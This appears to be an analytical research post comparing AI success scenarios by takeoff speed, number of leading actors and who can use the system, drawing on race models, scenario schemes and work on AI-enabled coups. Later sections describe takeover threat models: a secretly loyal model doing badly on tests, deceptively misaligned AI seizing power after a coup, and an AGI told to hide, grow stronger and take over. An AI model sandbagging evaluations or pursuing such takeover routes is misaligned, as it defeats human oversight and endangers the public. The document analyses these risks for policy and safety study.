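They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. The remaining term has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate from engineers' reported speed-ups that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. That gives the loop about 60% of the strength it needs. They don't rule out reaching the threshold soon, since the gain seems to be rising.

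The result is sensitive to the inputs. The same paper lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which would mean the loop is already strong enough. Another of the paper's methods points the other way. It estimates the missing term from the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. With the published values for the rest of that calculation, this share would have to be at least half to reach 15%, and companies publish almost no data on it. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence that takeoff is still far off.

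Crossing the threshold wouldn't by itself make takeoff fast. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year at the start and the elasticities stay constant. If the left side of the first condition is 1.1, the growth rate takes about four and a half years to double. If it is 1.5, the growth rate doubles in about eleven months. The elasticities may also fall. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that stop once AI has improved the easy parts of the process. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double in speed only once. Research may also run short of computing power for experiments, which took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 by one estimate they cite.

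*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with a "reproduction number", similar to the number of people one patient infects in an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI. Rapid progress does not show that the number has passed 1, because progress can have other causes, such as growing investment. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. Judging whether a slow-takeoff story is still realistic therefore requires measuring the self-improvement loop as well as recent progress.

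Forethought's best-known estimates concern a later stage, after AI has fully automated AI research. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled progress from better software alone. Their answer depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly further improvements become harder to find, and how far software is from its physical limits. They guessed that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. These estimates are consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak at present, because full automation would make it much stronger. Progress at this rate could still take months, which is "moderate" on Bostrom's scale, but it would leave very little time for the Research Assistant story.

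Luuk's argument concerns what happens once a superintelligence exists. He reasons that it would still have to run experiments to develop new technology, and that a clever choice of experiments doesn't make any single experiment faster. In his simulation, an agent with intelligence b picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is productive, the more intelligent agent finds the next productive one sooner by a factor of

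(b₁ + (1 − b₁) × r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂) × r)

where b₁ is the intelligence of the smarter agent and b₂ that of the ordinary one. With b₁ at 0.9 and b₂ at 0.1, the advantage is about 1.7 when half of the hypotheses are productive and about 8.3 when only one in a hundred is. It can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine. Across six simulated settings, Luuk found advantages between 1.8 and 8.9.

A fast takeoff in his sense needs both a large advantage and a short time in absolute terms, and the two don't always occur together. The superintelligent agent had its largest advantage over the ordinary one in the simulation of physical experiments, where each test took 100 times as long as a digital one. Yet even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish there, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Requiring permission for certain steps cut the advantage in the digital setting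 from 8.6 to 2.8.

The ceiling of nine follows from the numbers Luuk chose for the two agents, and in his model, greater intelligence doesn't make tests quicker or more informative. He also accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. We can infer little from his results about how quickly AI could become superintelligent, but they give some reason to doubt that it could then take over the world within days. If it couldn't, rivals and governments in the Sovereign Singleton scenario might still have time to respond after the crucial breakthrough.

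### Whether takeoff should come first

Two organisations that write AI scenarios for policymakers differ on whether to use takeoff to distinguish them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The Centre for Future Generations considered discontinuous takeoff as one of 25 variables but left it out of its final nine.

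The Government Office for Science gives no explicit reason for putting capability first. It comes closest in a table of how capability affects its other variables. Higher capability tends to go with more concentrated development, weaker security and less cooperation between countries. If these links are strong, scenarios on the same trajectory should resemble each other in other ways too. Readers can check this against the office's scores, which run from 1 to 5.

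| Scenario | AI progress | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

When the differences across the five scores are added up, Slow Burn is 9 points from Open Frontier, which shares its trajectory, but only 7 from Augmented Growth. Transformation Economy is 10 points from Augmented Growth but only 6 from Take-Off. Each of the first four scenarios is closest to one on a different trajectory. The comparison is crude because it treats a point on every scale as equal, and the office deliberately chose contrasting scenarios. Still, a reader who knows a scenario's trajectory can infer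 little about the rest of it.

The only scenario with a takeoff also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. No scenario combines a takeoff with cooperation between countries, so readers can't tell whether the danger comes from rapid progress or from the arms race that accompanies it. Geopolitics can also affect the pace of AI progress. In Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts the supply of computing power.

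Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a further difficulty for any scheme that starts with technology. He argues that society could change abruptly even while the technology advances gradually, because people react to what they expect AI to do. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the belief that superintelligence is close could likewise set off political conflict before superintelligence exists. Jedlička relies on historical comparisons and doesn't estimate how likely this is. If he is right, readers who take "slow takeoff" to mean "plenty of time to adapt" could be badly mistaken.

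The Centre left out discontinuous takeoff because it wanted variables that were as causally independent as possible. It classed a sudden jump as "upstream", meaning that the jump matters through its effect on something else, and said it "mostly leads to a higher chance of misalignment". The Centre already had a variable for whether a reliable alignment method exists, so a separate one for takeoff seemed to add little.

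The added row in Dai's table suggests that this reason is incomplete. A fast takeoff would ruin the Corrigible Contender story even if every AI in it were perfectly aligned, because the first system to take off would far surpass the others. The Centre's variable for a clear front-runner requires a lead of at least a year, but a much shorter lead could be decisive if takeoff took less than a month.

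The Centre also kept speed in part. One of the nine variables is whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. At exactly three times, a year's progress takes four months, which is much slower than a jump to superintelligence in under a month. Two scenarios could therefore have the same values on all nine variables but very different takeoffs. Two groups of scenarios in the finished set also have names that refer to speed, "Take-off" and "Plateau".

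Both organisations in effect treat AI progress as a cause of other things. This gives the Government Office for Science a natural way to group scenarios and the Centre a reason not to count a sudden jump separately. Which approach is better depends on the question. A team that wants to know how soon it must have safeguards ready should sort by speed first. The UK's health department, by contrast, assumed high AI capability when it adapted the government scenarios and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it, so capability, which had organised the original set, was the same in every scenario.

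Takeoff speed is a poor first heading for success stories. A "slow takeoff" heading would group the Corrigible Contender, in which many AIs compete for influence, with the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver, in which the major powers agree to hold AI back. Takeoff speed works better as a condition in each story's description, which would give the takeoff's start and end and its length in days, months or years.

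## Sorting by the number of leading actors

The number of actors in front at the end of a takeoff depends on its speed and on how far apart the actors were at the start. The row of Dai's table closest to polarity is the required capability advantage, which divides the five stories into three groups. In the table below, the first two columns come from Dai, and the other two follow from his descriptions.

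| Required advantage | Story | Leading actors at the crucial moment | What the lead is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sovereign Singleton | One | The AI takes control from everyone else |
| High | Pivotal Tool | One | The users carry out the act despite resistance |
| Low | Research Assistant | One, slightly ahead of others | The project stays in front while its assistants work |
| None | Corrigible Contender | Many | No lead needed, since each system only has to keep up |
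| None | Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Any number | No lead needed, since an agreement restrains rivals |

The Sovereign Singleton and the Pivotal Tool are opposites in autonomy, but both depend on one actor being far ahead. Someone who expects several companies to stay roughly level should doubt both scenarios, even if researchers solve every technical problem in them.

The two stories marked "None" have less in common. The Contender story needs many actors because it describes competition between them. The Improver story can involve two developers or fifty, as long as the agreement binds them all.

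The number of rivals can matter even when the lead is the same. A company with nine rivals a week behind it may cut more corners than a company with one rival that close.

### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

People usually describe a company's lead as a length of time, such as three months. Whether that is enough for a story marked "High" depends on how much more the leader's AI can do.

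Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that a rival follows the same path as the leader, m months later. If both started from a capability of C, then after t months the leader is at C × 2^(t/d) and the rival is at C × 2^((t − m)/d). Dividing the first by the second gives

lead in capability = 2^(m/d)

| Lead in time | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
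| 7 weeks | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

A three-month lead is hardly noticeable when capability doubles once a year, but it means an eightfold advantage when capability doubles every month. The formula also implies that a project needs a lead of d × log₂F months to be F times as capable as its rival. A tenfold advantage requires a lead of about 40 months at the slowest of the three rates, 13 months at the middle one and a little over three months at the fastest.

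The formula assumes that both projects follow the same path at the same rate. In practice, the leader may extend its lead by using its AI for research, or the rival may catch up by copying. If doubling times are getting shorter, the leader reaches the shorter ones first, so using the rival's current doubling time for d understates the gap.

Capability has no natural unit either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. A model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80, so a gap in index points can't go into the formula.

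A capability advantage also doesn't translate directly into power. An AI that is eight times better at software research doesn't give its owner eight times as many factories or soldiers. In one forum discussion, a commenter imagined an AI that was good only at choosing targets in a nuclear war. Many companies could build it, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could gain much from it. Small advantages can sometimes be enough, as when a few hundred Spaniards defeated the Aztec and Inca empires, but the Spaniards also had local allies and hostages, and disease happened to help them.

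A decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on the opposition as well as the leader. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, applies the same idea to the United States and China. It finds no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week before the other would automatically bring supremacy. Supremacy would depend on the size of the gap in capabilities, though a small gap could widen quickly once one side automates AI research.

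### Takeoff speed and the single winner

Competing projects rarely reach the same point on the same day. Bostrom argues that if takeoff lasts only days, even a small head start will probably leave one project as the sole owner of a superintelligence, able to stop its rivals and form a singleton. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects can go through it at the same time.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects progress to speed up sharply after a "crossover point", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He argues that this makes the leading project more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a slower takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls his arguments for a fast takeoff circular, because each is relevant only if some key part of the takeoff is already fast. This objection doesn't affect the inference from a fast takeoff to a single winner,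 but it makes the conclusion less useful as a forecast.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow takeoff could also produce a single winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, took as given Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument then has four steps:

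1. Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should give the same advantage.
3. A project can build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, because leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research.
4. The project can survive for a few years without selling its discoveries, because investors, a parent company or a government will pay for it.

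For the first step, Kokotajlo used chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world around 1910. For the third step, he pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. He concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over, whether or not it chose to.

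The argument holds even if the leader makes fewer discoveries than everyone else combined. Suppose the rest of the world makes and publishes 90 discoveries a year, while the leader makes 10 and keeps them secret. After three years, the rest of the world can use 270 discoveries, while the leader can use all 300, although it made only a tenth of them.

One objection is that other projects would form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard, because AI research depends on a small number of people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be a single project with a decisive advantage. This second reply stretches the meaning of "one actor", as he partly acknowledged, because an alliance that included most of the world would be very different from a company acting alone.

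Commenters also doubted that a project could keep its discoveries to itself for long. They argued that rivals could sell their discoveries and reinvest the money, which in a fast-growing economy would soon leave the secretive project short of funds. Kokotajlo accepted much of this but answered that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter noted that a company can sell the use of its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The objection is therefore weaker for a company that sells access to an AI than for one that sells machines its customers can take apart.

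The most damaging objection came from Kokotajlo himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage.) The lead in time is

lead in years = secret ideas held by the leader / ideas the rival gains per year

If the leader holds 30 secret ideas and the rival gains ten a year, the lead is three years. If all research becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 100 a year, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's second step, the lead needed for dominance also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has only a tenth of what it needs. To keep its three-year lead at the faster pace, it would have to hold 300 secret ideas.

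Kokotajlo illustrated this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks. The wind stands for public research.

This correction makes a single winner much less likely in a slow takeoff where many actors share the progress, but one is still possible if research is concentrated. Kokotajlo thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to win. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. The leader's share of research is therefore a better guide to the outcome of a slow takeoff than the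 number of months it is ahead.

### How a close race affects safety

The prospect of a single winner can make actors hurry. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that people who want the United States to race for AI rarely use the term "decisive strategic advantage" but have something similar in mind. For example, it cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of "robust military superiority".

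Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model such a race mathematically. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity: at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

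A high μ means skill matters more than risk-taking. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which makes little difference if the teams' capabilities span ten points.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, because it gets s instead of s × (1 − e). However, the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

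s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, written Δ (delta). To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than Δ. This isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

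s = Δ / e

If the lead (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e), the leader can take full precautions. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.25, the leader takes a 75% risk of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead reduces the risk to 50%.

In the third case, each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability x chooses a safety level of x / (e × n − e + 1), up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

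| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them make matters worse in their model. To their surprise, so does more information. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell when cutting corners would win the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

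Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. When teams know no one's capability, or everyone's, extra teams always increase the danger or leave it at zero. When all capabilities are public, for example, the same change raises the chance of disaster from about 10% to 22%.

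Full information can also be safer than partial information when enmity (e) and the importance of skill (μ) are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

The formula for the leader's safety helps explain the entries in Dai's table. A project with a large lead can give up some of it to take precautions, as the Sovereign Singleton and Pivotal Tool stories require. A Research Assistant project has a small lead, so it can take few precautions unless its rivals care less about beating it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams, and they mention agreements between teams as another way out of the race.

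The model covers a single race in which only the first AI matters. It therefore fits the run-up to that AI better than it fits a Corrigible Contender world, where systems keep competing for years after the first one appears. There, customers may leave a careless company, and companies can learn from each other's accidents. The model also counts only accidents. By that measure one team looks safest, because a team with no rivals would have no reason to take risks, but everyone else would then depend on what that team wanted to do with its AI.

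### Takahashi's four scenarios

The race model takes the number of teams as given. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, asks what would determine whether there is one winner. Koichi Takahashi, a researcher in Japan, first published the scheme in Japanese in 2018. It has four scenarios:

- **Singleton.** One AI keeps improving itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents.
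- **Multipolar.** A single winner is technically possible, but treaties, politics or interactions between the AIs prevent it, at least for the time being.
- **Ecosystem.** AIs reach a limit before any of them can dominate. Many of them then depend on each other and on human society, and nobody can shut them all down, just as nobody could now shut down the internet or the power grid.
- **Upper bound.** AIs that people design never get past a level below that of humans and can't operate without human instructions.

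The multipolar and ecosystem scenarios both contain many AIs and no ruler, but they differ in what prevents a singleton. In the multipolar scenario the obstacle is political, so a broken treaty or a terrorist attack could still lead to a singleton. In the ecosystem scenario the obstacle is technical or physical and doesn't depend on anyone's continued restraint. A Corrigible Contender story could belong to either, and its author should say which, because only the multipolar version needs continuing protection against one actor seizing control.

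Six constraints determine which scenario comes about.

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether an AI can handle a wide range of situations without instructions |
| Self-improvement | Whether an AI can design a better version of itself, which is easier if its parts can be improved separately |
| Energy efficiency | How much computation an AI can get from a given amount of energy |
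| Physical infrastructure | How fast an AI can develop new hardware, since experiments take time |
| Relative advantage | How much an AI gains over others by predicting their actions better |
| Locality | How fast an AI spread over a large area can react, since signals can't travel faster than light |

The first two constraints separate the upper-bound scenario from the rest. A singleton requires one AI to overcome or avoid all six constraints. It could do this by taking over most of the world's computing power or by improving its own hardware faster than anyone else.

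The constraint on relative advantage matters most for the lead formula. Takahashi argues that many prediction problems become much harder as they grow, so extra computing power brings only slow gains. Suppose computing power doubles every month, and looking one step further ahead doubles the work. An AI with a three-month lead then has eight times as much computing power as its rival but can look only three steps further ahead. Takahashi concludes that an AI would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any other to be sure of staying in control.

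Distance limits even an AI with huge resources. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, not far below the roughly 100 milliseconds a human brain takes to respond. An AI could place copies of itself around the world to react faster, but the copies would then need time to agree.

Takahashi allows one way around these limits, a "frozen accident" in which an AI gains a temporary advantage by luck and uses it to secure a permanent one before the others can catch up. This exception is important because his assumptions, that technology spreads at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out over time, favour a world of many actors. Someone who thinks, as Kokotajlo did in 2019, that a project can keep its discoveries secret for years should expect such accidents more often.

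Takahashi's scheme distinguishes reasons for having one winner or many, but it does not separate good outcomes from bad ones. A success story needs further conditions that explain why people do well in either case. The scheme also has no clear place for the Pivotal Tool, whose users gain an overwhelming advantage, use it once and then stop.

### Counting systems and counting actors

A world with many AIs isn't safe just because no single one is in control. In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that humans can lose power to AIs that seek it in ways their designers didn't intend. This can happen through one system, or through the combined effect of many that each gain a little, even if none ever dominates the others. A success scenario therefore has to specify what its AIs are like as well as its polarity. A Corrigible Contender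 story, for example, needs most of its AIs to accept correction, as well as a balance between them.

The danger is greater if the AIs have similar goals. In a discussion under his review, Kokotajlo described a revolution in which powerful AIs join together because they prefer a new order in which they make the decisions. A single coalition would then control a world that had looked multipolar, even though none of its members had been far ahead.

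The number of actors can also be unclear. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted all these copies as about ten minds. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so a million of them don't provide the safeguards that a million independent systems would. Anyone who calls a world multipolar should say whether they are counting states, companies, models or copies.

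### Who leads at present

Epoch AI tracks which publicly known model scores highest on its capabilities index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 lead changes up to June 2026. The median lead after GPT-4's lasted about seven weeks.

These are changes of model, so a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 for 98. OpenAI was in front for all 194 days, but they are counted as two separate leads. Epoch also counts every increase as a change, however small. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. Epoch's later table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty around each score is many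 times larger than that gap.

The number of leading companies depends on how far behind a company can be and still count as leading. In the same table, only OpenAI and Anthropic are within one point of the top score. Within seven points, or about half a year at the recent rate of progress, Google and Meta also count. Within 14 points, at least nine companies count, four of them Chinese.

The frontier has been multipolar by company but unipolar by country. Another comparison by Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States, with Chinese models behind by four to 14 months, and seven on average. Models with open weights have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

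A benchmark lead is much less than a strategic advantage. Benchmarks measure how well a model does on a set of tasks, but dominating other countries would also take computing power, money, weapons and the ability to withstand a response. GPT-4's lead of almost a year gave OpenAI nothing close to control over its competitors or governments. A lead may also not show up in public scores, because a company can use a stronger model internally for months before releasing it.

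Frequent changes of lead are evidence that no company is far ahead now. This counts against the Sovereign Singleton and Pivotal Tool stories if takeoff is slow, because they would then require one company to be far ahead. It counts against them less strongly if takeoff is fast, because a short lead could be enough. A seven-week lead would cover less than a twentieth of a three-year takeoff, but if takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would finish more than a month before its nearest rival began.

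## Sorting by who can use the system

A developer seven weeks ahead of everyone else can offer its system to the whole world or keep it for a dozen employees. In Dai's table, the entry for controlled access is "No" for the Corrigible Contender and "Yes" for the other four stories.

The four stories marked "Yes" don't all limit access in the same way. A limit has at least four parts: who may use the system, what they may use it for, who sets the rules, and how long the limit has to hold. The table below lists these parts for each story, based on Dai's descriptions and some inference where he gives no details.

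| Story | Who may use the AI | What for | Who sets the limit | How long it must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Its developers | Specifying its values | The project | Until launch |
| Pivotal Tool | A few users | The pivotal act | The project, or whoever controls it | Until nobody could use the AI to undo the act |
| Research Assistant | The project's staff | Research, or earning money | The project | While the project needs its lead |
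| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Specialists, or perhaps the public | Curing diseases and solving technical problems | The powers that made the agreement | Until researchers can build AI that is very capable and very safe |
| Corrigible Contender | Many people | Whatever each user wants | No central authority | No limit needed |

In the Sovereign Singleton story, access matters mainly before launch, because the AI takes no instructions afterwards. In the Pivotal Tool story, limiting access matters most after the AI is ready, and the limit may have to hold for decades.

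The "Yes" for the Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is the least certain. Its benefits can spread widely even if only a few laboratories have access, because a patient can benefit from a drug that an AI designed without ever using the AI. But in Shah's version, people use AI systems as tools to make better decisions and technologies, which sounds more like wide access to systems with limited abilities. Both versions could be safe, but the entry for Shah's would be "No".

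The Research Assistant is also ambiguous. A project can keep all its assistants to itself, or it can sell access to some of them to pay for computing power. If it sold access, it would have millions of customers for one system and a few dozen users for another.

### Limits on access in practice

Developers already give different people different versions of the same system. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), as of April 2025 employees could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and the public got a more restricted version months later. OpenAI, for example, wrote that the models it kept for research would not refuse a request even if the answer was unsafe. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first three months of 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and hadn't released it four months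 later.

Anyone could therefore use the public version of such a model for ordinary work, but only insiders could use the newest version or the one without guardrails. Describing a scenario only as "wide access" leaves out which version the public gets.

The amount of computing power a user can use also matters. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% when OpenAI let it compute for longer before answering. Two people with permission to use the same model can therefore get very different results. Davidson and colleagues expect senior figures in an AI project to have an advantage, because they influence how the project divides its computing power.

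How long a limit can last depends partly on how quickly outsiders can build something equivalent. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls threefold each year. If a developer can afford only 1/F of the computing power that the leader used, it can reach the leader's present level after

log₃ F years

A developer with a third of the leader's computing power would need one year, and one with a tenth would need about 2.1 years. This fits Davidson and colleagues' statement that groups with fewer resources can often replicate frontier capabilities a year or two later.

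The four-month lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models is much shorter. By the formula, it would mean that their developers can afford about 70% as much computing power as the leaders. They may spend less than that and catch up in other ways, such as by learning from the leaders' published methods. Either way, a company that restricts a dangerous ability can't expect to keep it from the public for long unless developers of open models withhold it too. Thieves could shorten the period further by stealing the weights.

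During a takeoff, even a short delay before public release may leave the public with a far weaker system than the one insiders are using. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. They compare this to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

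### An obedient AI with very few users

Suppose researchers have built an AI that does what its user means and stops when told. To see how much access matters on its own, we can keep the AI the same and change only the number of people who can command it.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems much more capable than those of 2025 could help a few people, or even one, take over a country. These systems would surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The three risk factors they list are exclusive access to such systems, AI workforces openly loyal to a single leader, and AI systems with secret loyalties.

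They begin with the size of the workforce that one person could command. The number of human-equivalent copies an AI company could run is

copies = available computing power / computing power per copy

They assume the largest company will have computing power of 10²³ operations per second in 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so the copies could do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

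About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. One company's AI workforce would be a quarter of that size at the low end of the range and 2,500 times as large at the high end. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible, because AI will probably become more efficient than the brain. Even at the low end, the AI workforce would outnumber human researchers in many fields.

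The number of copies matters because rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers often refuse to take part in a coup, officials refuse orders they consider wrong, and employees report what they see. An obedient AI removes these checks. The obedience that keeps a system under its user's control in Dai's stories also makes it more useful to someone attempting a coup.

Exclusive access could come about without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues describe three steps:

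1. A developer restricts its most dangerous abilities for good reasons, such as keeping them from terrorists. Even most employees lose full access.
2. The chief executive asks for an exemption to be more productive, or a head of state asks for one on grounds of national security. Employees can do little to stop them.
3. AI takes over the work of developing AI, so the human researchers who used to need access no longer do.

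A few leaders could have access to much stronger systems than anyone else knows about. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. A leader could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

From there, the leader could use AI to develop weapons without human workers who might warn the public, or to hack the army's existing robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. The AI could also help with an ordinary political takeover by planning propaganda and finding weaknesses in constitutional law.

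One reply is that access may not become so exclusive. In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues count four groups training the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty since. They consider this trend weaker than the pressures toward concentration, which include rising costs and government centralisation. Even if several companies were equally advanced, the leaders of each could have exclusive access to its best system. Those leaders would find it harder to overpower everyone else, but their employees and customers would be no better able to check what they were doing.

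Another reply is that developers can train the AI to refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules under which AI systems follow the law and won't help anyone insert secret loyalties. This could work, but the AI would no longer be completely obedient to its user. The rules may also be hard to specify, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal, and a user can give the AI false information about recent events. A success story that relies on such refusals should include them in its description of the system, since "corrigible" suggests that the AI would obey.

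Davidson and colleagues also want several independent groups to have access to advanced capabilities, security measures to hold even against senior executives, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but argue that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that people may never try to seize power if they don't see a clear opportunity.

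They don't say how many leaders would want to seize power or give a probability of a coup. Their argument therefore shows how exclusive access could cause a disaster, but says little about how likely one is. Someone who uses it against a Pivotal Tool story still has to judge how likely the people in charge are to seize power.

A commenter on a forum post about the report, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a human coup attempt would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. Davidson and colleagues likewise think a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might succeed only until the AI took over. Restricting the AI to a few people also leaves fewer people able to notice if it is less obedient than its developers think.

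### An obedient AI with very many users

Wide access prevents one person from having the only powerful AI, but it creates a different danger. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, describes it in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). His argument has three steps:

1. The first AGIs will probably follow instructions. This is easier to achieve than giving them good values of their own, it lets people correct mistakes, and it suits the people in charge.
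2. In a fairly slow takeoff, nobody will use the first AGI for a pivotal act. It would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve to try.
3. More and more people will therefore control AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody orders one to hide, become stronger and take over.

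Better computer security may not prevent the last step, because an AGI could secretly build its own factories, underground or even away from Earth, and develop new weapons there. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win. He compares the situation to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. The game is played only once, so nobody can punish an attacker in a later round, and the number of players keeps growing.

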